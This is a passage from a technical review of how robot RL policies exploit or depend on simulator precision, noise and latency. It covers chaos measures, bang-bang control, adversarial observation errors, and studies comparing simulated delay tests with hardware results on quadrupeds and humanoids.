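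The experiments tested SAC, TD3 (a related algorithm) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, on seven simulated tasks, with three training runs for each combination of algorithm and task. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the walker and cheetah tasks. In one test with a SAC walker, changing the starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge noticeably after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably.

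A policy can produce chaotic dynamics and still earn a high return. Dreamer V3 averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000 on Walker Walk with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.16. At that rate per step, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps.

Chaos also doesn't show that the policy exploited the simulator. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the exponent, measured over a finite time, depends on the system's dynamics, actuation and damping as well as on the policy. Young and Pugeault compared their policies with a controller that takes no actions, which had an exponent of zero. But a walker that takes no actions presumably ends up lying on the floor, so this baseline doesn't show how much divergence is unavoidable in an upright walker. A better comparison would be another policy that walks at the same speed.

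The exponent is also a poor guide to noise tolerance. Young and Pugeault penalized Dreamer V3 for actions whose predicted outcomes vary widely, trained it without noise, and tested it with Gaussian noise in the observations.

| Task | Exponent without the penalty | Exponent with the penalty | Effect of the penalty on returns under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | Improved |
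| Cartpole Swingup | 0.015 | 0.024 | Improved |
| Walker Stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | Little change |
| Walker Walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | Improved |
| Walker Run | 0.135 | 0.111 | Improved |
| Cheetah Run | 0.034 | 0.028 | Little change |

The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, where tolerance of noise hardly changed, and rose on Cartpole Swingup, where tolerance improved. The penalty evidently helped, but not simply by reducing chaos. The replay check needs to compare averages over many episodes, because two chaotic runs will differ for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

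### Changing the physics while leaving the sensing intact

Noise and delay degrade the policy's observations. To test whether the policy exploits the simulator's physics, an experimenter should keep those observations exact and immediate and change the simulation instead.

Running Walker2D with eight physics steps per control step instead of four, each half as long, leaves the control timing unchanged but simulates the motion more accurately. A large drop in return would suggest that the gait depended on numerical error. Switching to another solver, the routine that calculates the contact forces, tests for the same problem.

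Changing the stiffness or friction of the floor is a different kind of test because it alters the physical task, so even a policy with a realistic gait may lose some return. Testing a slow, hand-designed gait on the new floor shows how much the change harms walking in general, and retraining a policy there shows whether the original speed is still possible. If retraining restores the speed, the first policy had adapted too closely to one floor. If it doesn't, the speed probably depended on the original contact model.

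Such a test would suit the foot-jittering gaits that Lupu and colleagues found. But it can miss a trick that works at every simulator setting, because those settings may all share an unrealistic assumption.

### Jerky and on-off actions

Commands that jump rapidly between extremes can be the correct solution to the task, even though they look like exploitation because a physical motor cannot follow them. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal control theory to explain why. Suppose the action a lies between −1 and 1 and affects the motion linearly, and the reward depends only on the state. At each moment, the benefit of an action is then proportional to a, so the best choice is one of the two extremes unless the constant of proportionality is zero. This is called bang-bang control, and a penalty proportional to a² generally removes it.

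Walker2D's small torque penalty is such a cost. If a unit of torque at one joint adds b to later reward, and b is the same across the torque range, the best torque maximises

b a − 0.001 a²,

which gives a = 500 b, cut off at −1 and 1. The joint goes to its limit whenever the size of b exceeds 0.002, in a task where walking at 2 m/s earns about 3 per step. Frequent full torque in Walker2D is therefore weak evidence of anything except a cheap torque penalty.

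Seyde and colleagues tested the theory by restricting four learning algorithms to the extreme actions. On most of the simulated tasks, these policies did about as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary policies also tended towards the extremes, particularly on the walker and quadruped tasks. On Cartpole Swingup, where large actions are penalized, the ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up but almost no force to balance it.

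Jerky control can also result from poor training. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a one-dimensional task without noise or complex dynamics, in which the best action equals the remaining distance to a goal. The algorithms they tried still learned something close to an on-off response and oscillated around the goal. Access to the exact state cannot explain this, because a smooth policy with the same access would have done better.

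To measure jerkiness, Mysore and colleagues split the sequence of actions into frequencies and calculate

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × Σ M_i f_i,

where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of actions per second. Lower values are smoother. At Walker2D's 125 actions a second, switching direction at every step is an oscillation of 62.5 Hz, which counts 31 times as much as an oscillation of the same size at 2 Hz.

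They then trained policies with penalties for changing the action between successive steps and between similar states. With PPO on the Ant task, the penalties reduced the jerkiness score from 6.1 to 1.6 (in thousandths), while the return rose from 3,735 to 4,257, a difference within the variation between training runs. With TD3 on a pendulum task, jerkiness fell from 43.9 to 5.9, but the return also fell slightly, from −153 to −173. On a physical drone, smoother control cut power consumption by almost 80%.

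Retraining the policy with a smoothness penalty is a useful extra check. If the retrained policy earns the same return in the unmodified simulator, the jerky actions were unnecessary. If the return falls sharply, the fast switching contributed to the original return, and the experimenter should compare the original policy's commands with the motor's limits on torque, speed and response time. A smooth policy can still exploit errors in the simulator's contact model, so this check cannot rule out exploitation.

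### Worst-case errors in the readings

Random noise may miss the errors that harm a policy most. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) limited errors to 0.05 in each normalised reading, left the true state unchanged, and searched for the most harmful errors. A PPO policy for Walker2D earned a reward of 4,620 without errors and 4,480 with random ones, but only 914 under the strongest attack.

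*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a stronger method. Once a policy is frozen, the policy and simulator together form an ordinary decision process for an attacker, whose action is the false reading and whose reward is the negative of the robot's. A standard learning algorithm can therefore train the attacker. On Ant and Half Cheetah, the attacker made the robot run backwards.

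The researchers also trained policies that could tolerate such attacks. These policies had memory, were trained alongside an attacker, and were penalized for responding sharply to small changes in the readings.

| Task | Ordinary policy, no errors | Ordinary policy, random errors | Ordinary policy, worst errors found | Attack-trained policy, no errors | Attack-trained policy, worst errors found |
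|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2D | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| Half Cheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Random errors damaged the Walker2D policy much more here than in the 2020 paper, although the limit on the errors was the same. A random-noise score from one study is evidently not a fixed property of the task.

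Even a linear rule has a large gap between the effects of random and worst-case errors, so such a gap is not in itself a sign of exploitation. Suppose a rule adds up n readings with equal weights, and each reading can be wrong by up to ε. Random, uniform errors mostly cancel, and their combined effect has a standard deviation of ε√(n/3). Errors chosen by an attacker can add up to nε, which is √(3n) times as much. That is about 7 times for Walker2D's 17 readings and 18 times for the 111 readings in this version of Ant. The attacker can also push in the same direction at every step, as a bias does.

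The split introduced at the start of this section is more informative. In Half Cheetah, the ordinary policy lost 7,777 in return to the worst errors found. The attack-trained policy still earned 4,806 under its own worst errors, so about 70% of the ordinary policy's loss was avoidable. The avoidable share was about 70% in Ant and 64% in Walker2D, but only 45% in Hopper. These figures depend on how well the search found each policy's worst errors, but they suggest that most of the loss on three of the four tasks came from ordinary fragility that high returns did not require.

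### Controllers that relied on too little or too much noise

Documenting exploitation requires identifying a mechanism, and the clearest examples come from a much simpler robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They simulated it using measurements from the real robot and used artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies and selects controllers, to produce neural networks for avoiding obstacles and for finding a lamp.

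They evolved controllers with no noise, with noise at the level they had measured, and with twice that level. They did five runs per level for each task, 30 in all. They then put the controllers on the robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise during evolution | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
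| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The averages are only rough evidence, because the researchers scored subjectively and controllers at the same noise level differed by several points. Two individual failures are more informative than the averages.

One obstacle-avoiding controller, evolved without noise, turned through exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the simulated room indefinitely. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted out of this pattern and hit obstacles on the side its network ignored. The controller's score had depended on perfectly repeatable turns.

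A light-seeking controller evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the signals from its two light sensors were both slightly too weak to drive it forward. In the simulation, the excess noise regularly pushed both signals over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it mostly jittered from side to side.

Retraining under noise can thus create a new form of exploitation, in which the policy depends on the noise itself. Testing the retrained policy with less noise than in training would reveal this dependence. Scores alone cannot establish exploitation; Jakobi and colleagues identified both mechanisms by examining the robot's behaviour and how the controller produced it.

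### An invented policy, checked step by step

In this invented example, a Walker2D policy runs at 4 m/s and gets a return of about 5,000. With a total delay of 24 milliseconds, or three control steps, it falls after about a second and gets a return of 600.

| Check | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with the delay and an action history | 4,000 | At most 1,000 of the return required immediate readings |
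| Retrain with the delay but only the latest reading | 1,500 | Without the first result, the task would have looked nearly impossible |
| Calculate the margin in mid-stance | 20 ms; the policy survives 16 ms and falls at 24 ms | Ordinary fragility |
| Corrupt one reading at a time | The largest loss comes from the torso's angular velocity | The policy depends on a reading that balance requires |
| Replay the actions from a shifted start | The walker falls within a second | The gait needs feedback |
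| Halve the physics step, exact readings | 4,950 | Little use of numerical error |
| Soften the floor, exact readings | 3,200; a slow hand-designed gait keeps 95% of its return | The fast gait depends on stiff contact |
| Retrain on the softer floor, exact readings | 3,300 | The original speed may not be available there |
| Retrain with a larger torque penalty, exact readings | Torque at its limit on 15% of steps instead of 70%; speed 3.8 m/s | The on-off actions were mostly unnecessary |

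The collapse under delay is mainly ordinary fragility. The policy failed at a delay close to its calculated margin, and a retrained policy avoided 3,400 of the 4,400 points of return that the original lost. Most of the original policy's return therefore did not depend on access to the state without delay.

The policy may still have exploited the simulator in another way, because about a third of its return depended on a stiff floor, which the delay test would not have shown. Running the delay-trained policy on the softer floor would show whether it has the same dependence. If its return fell from 4,000 to 2,700, it would have learned to cope with late readings but would still rely on stiff contact. Whether that reliance counts as exploitation depends on how stiff the robot's actual floor and feet are.

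### When relying on exact state is the right answer

A serious objection to calling any of this exploitation is that the fault lies in the specification. The designer specified a task with exact readings, so a policy that uses them fully is doing what the designer asked, and ignoring accurate information would be a mistake.

A simple case in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper supports the objection. A robot moves on a small grid towards a target and has to avoid traps. The researchers calculated the exact optimal policy without a neural network. An attacker who could shift the reported position by one square could repeatedly send the robot into a trap. A controller with only eight memory states, calculated for the task with false readings, earned nearly the full reward. The first policy was a correct solution to the original task, which had no false readings. Seyde and colleagues' theory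 supports the same view of on-off actions, and Doyle's counterexample shows that an optimal controller can have almost no stability margin.

The objection is right about the policy, but the claim under test also concerns what people infer from the return. A return of 5,000 in Walker2D is good evidence that an algorithm can find fast gaits when the state is exact and commands take effect at once, which may be all that researchers comparing algorithms on that task need. It is poor evidence that a robot with this body could run at 4 m/s, because the specification left out the noise and delays that every such robot faces. "Exploitation" is a reasonable name for the part of the return that supports only the conclusion about the algorithm, provided that the word doesn't imply intent or a training error.

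The objection is also limited to policies whose high return requires precision, so it does not excuse a fragile policy when a sturdier one performs almost as well. In Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft example, policies with similar costs had very different margins, and the attack-trained Ant policy's nominal return was only 6% lower than the ordinary policy's. A reward that measures only nominal performance does not favor the sturdier of two such policies, so the designer has to add that preference through the reward or the training conditions.

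## Comparing the test results with physical robots

A simulated noise or delay test helps an engineer choose a policy for a robot only if the policies that do badly in the test also do badly on hardware. In one 2026 comparison on a four-legged robot, the results of a delay test matched those on hardware, while the ordinary simulated score would have led an engineer to choose the wrong policy.

### Two quadruped policies and a 20-millisecond delay

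In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree Go2 to follow velocity commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground. The policies receive a map of the terrain height and issue joint targets 50 times a second. During training, a policy received less reward whenever it exceeded an operating limit, such as 20 newton-metres of joint torque. One policy, LP, was trained without an energy penalty, and the other, LEP, with a penalty proportional to the mechanical power of its joints.

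Without delay, LP reached harder terrain and followed its commands slightly more accurately than the other policy. Kordos and colleagues then froze both policies and delayed every action by 20 milliseconds, or one control step. Neither policy had been trained with this delay.

| Simulated result | LP | LEP |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain level reached | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Velocity error, no delay | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
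| Velocity error, 20 ms delay | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Energy per metre, relative to the robot's weight | 1.18 | 0.28 |

On the physical robot, with a commanded speed of 1 m/s, any manual intervention counted as a failure.

| Course | LP | LEP |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Upward ramp, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm obstacles, then a downward ramp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

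Kordos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the gaits. LP bounds, with no foot on the ground 22% to 26% of the time, while LEP trots and always keeps at least one foot down. A robot in the air cannot push against the ground to correct its motion, so a late leg movement has more serious consequences. In one simulated run with the delay, LP tipped over after about five seconds while LEP kept trotting.

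This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate timing. In simulation, LP's body accelerated vertically three and a half times as much as LEP's, and its joint accelerations were 65% higher. LP exceeded an operating limit on less than 1% of control steps in simulation, but on 14% to 16% of steps on the two obstacle courses, compared with about 1% for LEP on those courses. The hard landings may have required more than the motors could deliver, or LP may have exceeded the limits because it was already stumbling.

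The hardware evidence is also thin. If the two policies were equally reliable, a split as uneven as 0 against 4 successes would occur about 5% of the time, given four successes in ten trials. For 3 against 5, the figure is 44%. The delay test used only one value, 20 milliseconds, so it doesn't show where either policy starts to fail. That value is the length of a control step, not a measurement of the Go2's latency. Kordos and colleagues ran the test after the hardware trials, to explain the results rather than predict them. Even a test with no predictive value would have an even chance of ranking two policies correctly.

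Retraining LP with random action delays and testing it again on the obstacle courses would be more informative. If it still used a bounding gait but now succeeded, late actions would be the likely cause of the original failures. If it still failed, impacts or motor limits would be more likely causes.

A delay test can miss violations of the motors' operating limits, as a third policy shows. This policy had the terrain map and the energy penalty but no operating limits in training. It reached terrain level 2.5 in simulation, which Kordos and colleagues attribute to exploiting simulator inaccuracies, and its worst joint exceeded a limit on 53% of control steps. They judged it unfit for the robot. Comparing the commands with the motors' limits reveals this problem in the unmodified simulator, without added noise or delay.

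### Adding the robot's latency to training

An earlier study tested more directly whether latency causes failures on hardware. Tan and colleagues measured two delays on the Minitaur: 3 milliseconds for the motor controller's own feedback loop, and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the loop that includes the policy. They then trained three groups of trotting controllers:

- in the standard simulator, with neither latency nor a realistic motor model
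- in the same simulator, with random pushes
- with random pushes, latency and a realistic motor model

Each group had 100 controllers, trained with different settings and random seeds. The three with the highest simulated returns in each group were each run three times on the robot. All of them had done well in simulation. On the robot, those from the first two groups did poorly, while those from the third performed about as well as they had in simulation.

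The second group's failure is consistent with Venkataraman and Seiler's finding that training with stronger random disturbances did not improve stability margins. Latency was only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues found that controllers trained without the latency, or without the motor model, did not work on the robot.

Controllers given motor angles as well as body tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Controllers given only tilt and rotation, and trained with randomisation, stayed balanced for the full six seconds in all nine runs. Picking the best of 100 controllers by simulated return may have made failures in the other setups more likely, since it favours controllers that benefit from simulator errors.

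Adding a delay to the simulator doesn't always make a policy work on the physical robot. For the ANYmal quadruped, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* compared a motor model learned from data with an ideal motor model and a hand-built model that had several delays tuned to real measurements. With policies trained on either the ideal or the hand-built model, the robot's limbs shook violently and it could not take a single step without falling. The hand-built model still failed after more than a week of tuning. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, so their response time depends on the size of the movement. A sweep over fixed delays would not capture this variation either.

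### Slower policies on ANYmal

A later study on ANYmal C avoided much of this difficulty by running the policy less often. Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2022) trained policies that issue joint targets between 5 and 200 times a second, as described in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*. They did not randomise the physics during training but did use a learned motor model.

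In simulation, they then increased the delay of the joint commands until the robot's body dropped and hit the ground or its own feet. The table includes the 8 Hz result from the study's online supplement, *Analysis*. The last column converts each delay into control steps.

| Policy rate | Longest delay tolerated | In control steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 90 ms | 0.45 |
| 8 Hz | 90 ms | 0.7 |
| 10 Hz | 90 ms | 0.9 |
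| 25 Hz | 65 ms | 1.6 |
| 50 Hz | 50 ms | 2.5 |
| 100 Hz | 30 ms | 3 |
| 200 Hz | 20 ms | 4 |

In milliseconds, the slow policies tolerate the most delay, but in control steps the order is reversed. Milliseconds are the relevant unit here, because the robot's latency doesn't shrink when its policy runs faster.

Gangapurwala and colleagues suggest that a slow policy works more like a planner. At 5 Hz, a joint has almost settled at its target before the next one arrives, so the details of the motor's response hardly affect the next reading. At 200 Hz, the joint is still moving, and the policy has to account for how the motor responds. Training also adapts slow policies to old information, since a 5 Hz policy's command stays in force for 200 milliseconds.

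The hardware results matched the delay test at one end of the range. The 200 Hz policy issued aggressive commands that made the joints vibrate. The vibration decreased at lower rates and disappeared at 25 Hz and below. At 8 Hz, the robot covered two metres in about 1.33 seconds, or 1.5 m/s. It also walked over railway sleepers and steps when using a version of the policy that received terrain readings.

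The delay test was misleading for the 5 Hz policy, which tied for the greatest delay tolerance but on the robot could manage only slow movements and could not recover once it became unstable. In the one-variable system, a lower gain likewise tolerated more delay but corrected errors more slowly. A test of recovery from pushes should therefore accompany a delay test.

High-frequency control can be robust. In simulation, a 200 Hz policy with terrain readings succeeded on stairs in 52% of runs. Adding a history of joint readings and randomising the physics during training raised this to 95%, about the same as a 10 Hz policy with the same additions.

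What a simulated test predicts for the physical robot also depends on the criterion for success. In another simulated test, the 10 Hz policy kept walking when the joint controller ran at only 13 Hz, so a test that counted only falls would have passed that setting. But Gangapurwala and colleagues considered anything below 25 Hz unsuitable for the robot because the joints oscillated significantly.

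### What survived 320 milliseconds

Weddington and colleagues report a gait for the 300-dollar Mini Pupper 2 that is robust to a much larger delay, 320 milliseconds of additional latency. They trained the policy with delays of 66 to 86 milliseconds, around the 76 they had measured. The policy uses an LSTM, a network that carries an internal memory from one time step to the next.

For the 320-millisecond test, Weddington and colleagues fed the network observations from its training simulator, without using the robot, delayed only the joint readings, and examined the resulting commands. The LSTM kept producing a regular rhythm, while a network without memory produced thigh movements only about a third as large. The test measured the shape of the commands, not falls or distance walked, and a network can issue regular commands even after its robot has fallen. Body tilt and rotation readings had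 no extra delay, so the test was also milder than an equal delay in the motors, which would make every correction late.

On the physical robot, a delay in the joint sensors would have made no difference, because the LSTM did not use them. Instead, it received joint positions that a forward model estimated from the commands, using a small network for each joint. Only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's rotation and the direction of gravity. The robot walked forwards, backwards and sideways and turned on command, which shows that the design works with the actual 76-millisecond delay, but not that the robot could walk with a delay of nearly 400 milliseconds. Raffin and colleagues' oscillators on the elastic quadruped also avoided bad joint readings by not using joint sensors.

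Weddington and colleagues chose this design partly because of a noise test. They added the same level of Gaussian noise to all the simulated joint readings and compared the resulting gait with the gait they got by setting those readings to zero. Above a standard deviation of about 0.2, the noisy readings produced the worse gait. The position noise measured on the robot is about half that level, and the velocity noise is far above it. But the test added noise to positions, velocities and motor effort together, and these have different units, so 0.2 is not a threshold for velocity alone. Testing each kind of reading separately would show whether the real position readings were worth keeping.

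### Checking a test's predictions

To validate a noise or delay test, an experimenter needs results for the same policies in simulation and on the robot, and the predictions have to come first. One procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the robot's latency and sensor errors, and put those values into the simulator.
2. Choose several policies, including some with similar nominal returns but different tolerance of delay.
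3. Record the predicted ranking and the definition of failure before any policy runs on the robot.
4. Run the policies on the robot in random order, over the same courses, with as many trials as the hardware can stand.
5. Compare the robot's ranking with the prediction, and with the ranking by nominal return.

The comparison with nominal return matters because a good policy may do well in every test. The delay test is useful only if it predicts performance on the physical robot better than nominal return, which the experimenter already has.

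The invented example below shows how to make the comparison.

| Policy | Simulated success, no delay | Simulated success, measured delay | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 97% | 75% | 80% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| D | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.4 for the delay test and −0.2 for the test without delay. A correlation of 0.4 looks mediocre, but the delay test identified the one bad policy and misordered only policies that perform almost equally well.

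*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes the mean maximum rank violation, a measure that accounts for the size of such mistakes. For each policy, the experimenter takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulation ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. The average is 6 percentage points for the delay test and 46 for the test without delay. An engineer who relied on the delay test would lose little performance, whereas one who relied on the test without delay would choose the worst policy.

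There must be enough hardware trials to establish how the policies rank on the real robot. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points after five trials and 11 after 20. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot and in a scanned virtual copy of the same room. The 405 runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

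Kadian and colleagues compared nine policies in simulation and on a real robot. At first, success in simulation barely predicted success on the real robot (Pearson correlation 0.18). Almost every policy scored close to 100% in simulation, partly because the simulated robot could slide along walls after a collision. The policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped on contact. Turning off sliding in the simulator raised the correlation to 0.844. The researchers chose that setting using the same nine policies, so the correlation could be lower for new ones.

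Kadian and colleagues also tried adding motor noise at various levels, but the simulation was most predictive with none. They suggest that their noise model, which came from another group's measurements, did not match their robot. The wrong noise can evidently make a simulation less useful for choosing a policy.

Legged robots can be harder to predict. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 policies for the G1 humanoid, saved at different points in two training runs. Training reward correlated negatively with performance on the robot. Neither an ordinary simulated test nor one with forces chosen by a trained attacker had a rank correlation with robot performance above 0.25. Their method, which calculates the worst average reward if the robot visits states in somewhat different proportions from the simulation, reached 0.55 at its best setting. With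 13 policies, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, and picking the best setting makes a chance result more likely.

In a second experiment, Khor and Weng had five policies walk over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and simulated the disturbance with random forces on the feet and ankles. The simulated and real rankings agreed perfectly when the score combined posture, joint movement and stability, but their correlation was −0.3 when the score covered only stability. A test validated for one measure of performance may therefore not be valid for another.

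A test that ranks policies correctly may still give inaccurate failure rates. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from a real scene ranked three robot-arm policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low.

An experimenter can also check a delay test with a single policy. This involves adding a command buffer to the robot's software and increasing the delay until the robot starts to fail. If the robot's own latency is 24 milliseconds and it fails with 16 more, the same policy should fail in simulation at a total of about 40 milliseconds. A large difference would mean that the simulation has an error in something other than the delay.

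### Failures that need a different test

Noise and delay tests leave the simulated body and ground unchanged, so they can't reveal errors in either. Tan and colleagues first modeled motor torque as proportional to current. On the real Minitaur, torque levels off at high currents, and the robot often sank to the floor or could not lift its feet while running controllers that worked in simulation. Weddington and colleagues found that the response of the Mini Pupper's servos varied between joints and over the gait. Their standard servo model was wrong by 0.1 to 1.8 radians, even though it included the measured delay.

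The ground can cause failures too. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid that weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained one group of policies with sensor noise, delays of up to 10 milliseconds, and varied friction, mass and motor properties. These policies walked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor, but the policies from every training run fell on a gym mat six centimetres thick.

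A second group of policies trained with the same delays but without sensor noise. During training, small neural networks with random weights added torques that depended on the robot's state, imitating a wide range of errors in the motors and the ground. All the policies in this group crossed the mat. A third group, trained with random torques that did not depend on the state, had mixed results.

The groups of policies ranked in the same order in a simulated test of the ground. Cha and colleagues made the simulated floor softer and rougher, changed the robot's feet, and ran three policies from each group for 60 seconds. All three from the first group fell within six seconds, two of the three trained with random torques fell later, and all three trained with the neural networks stayed up.
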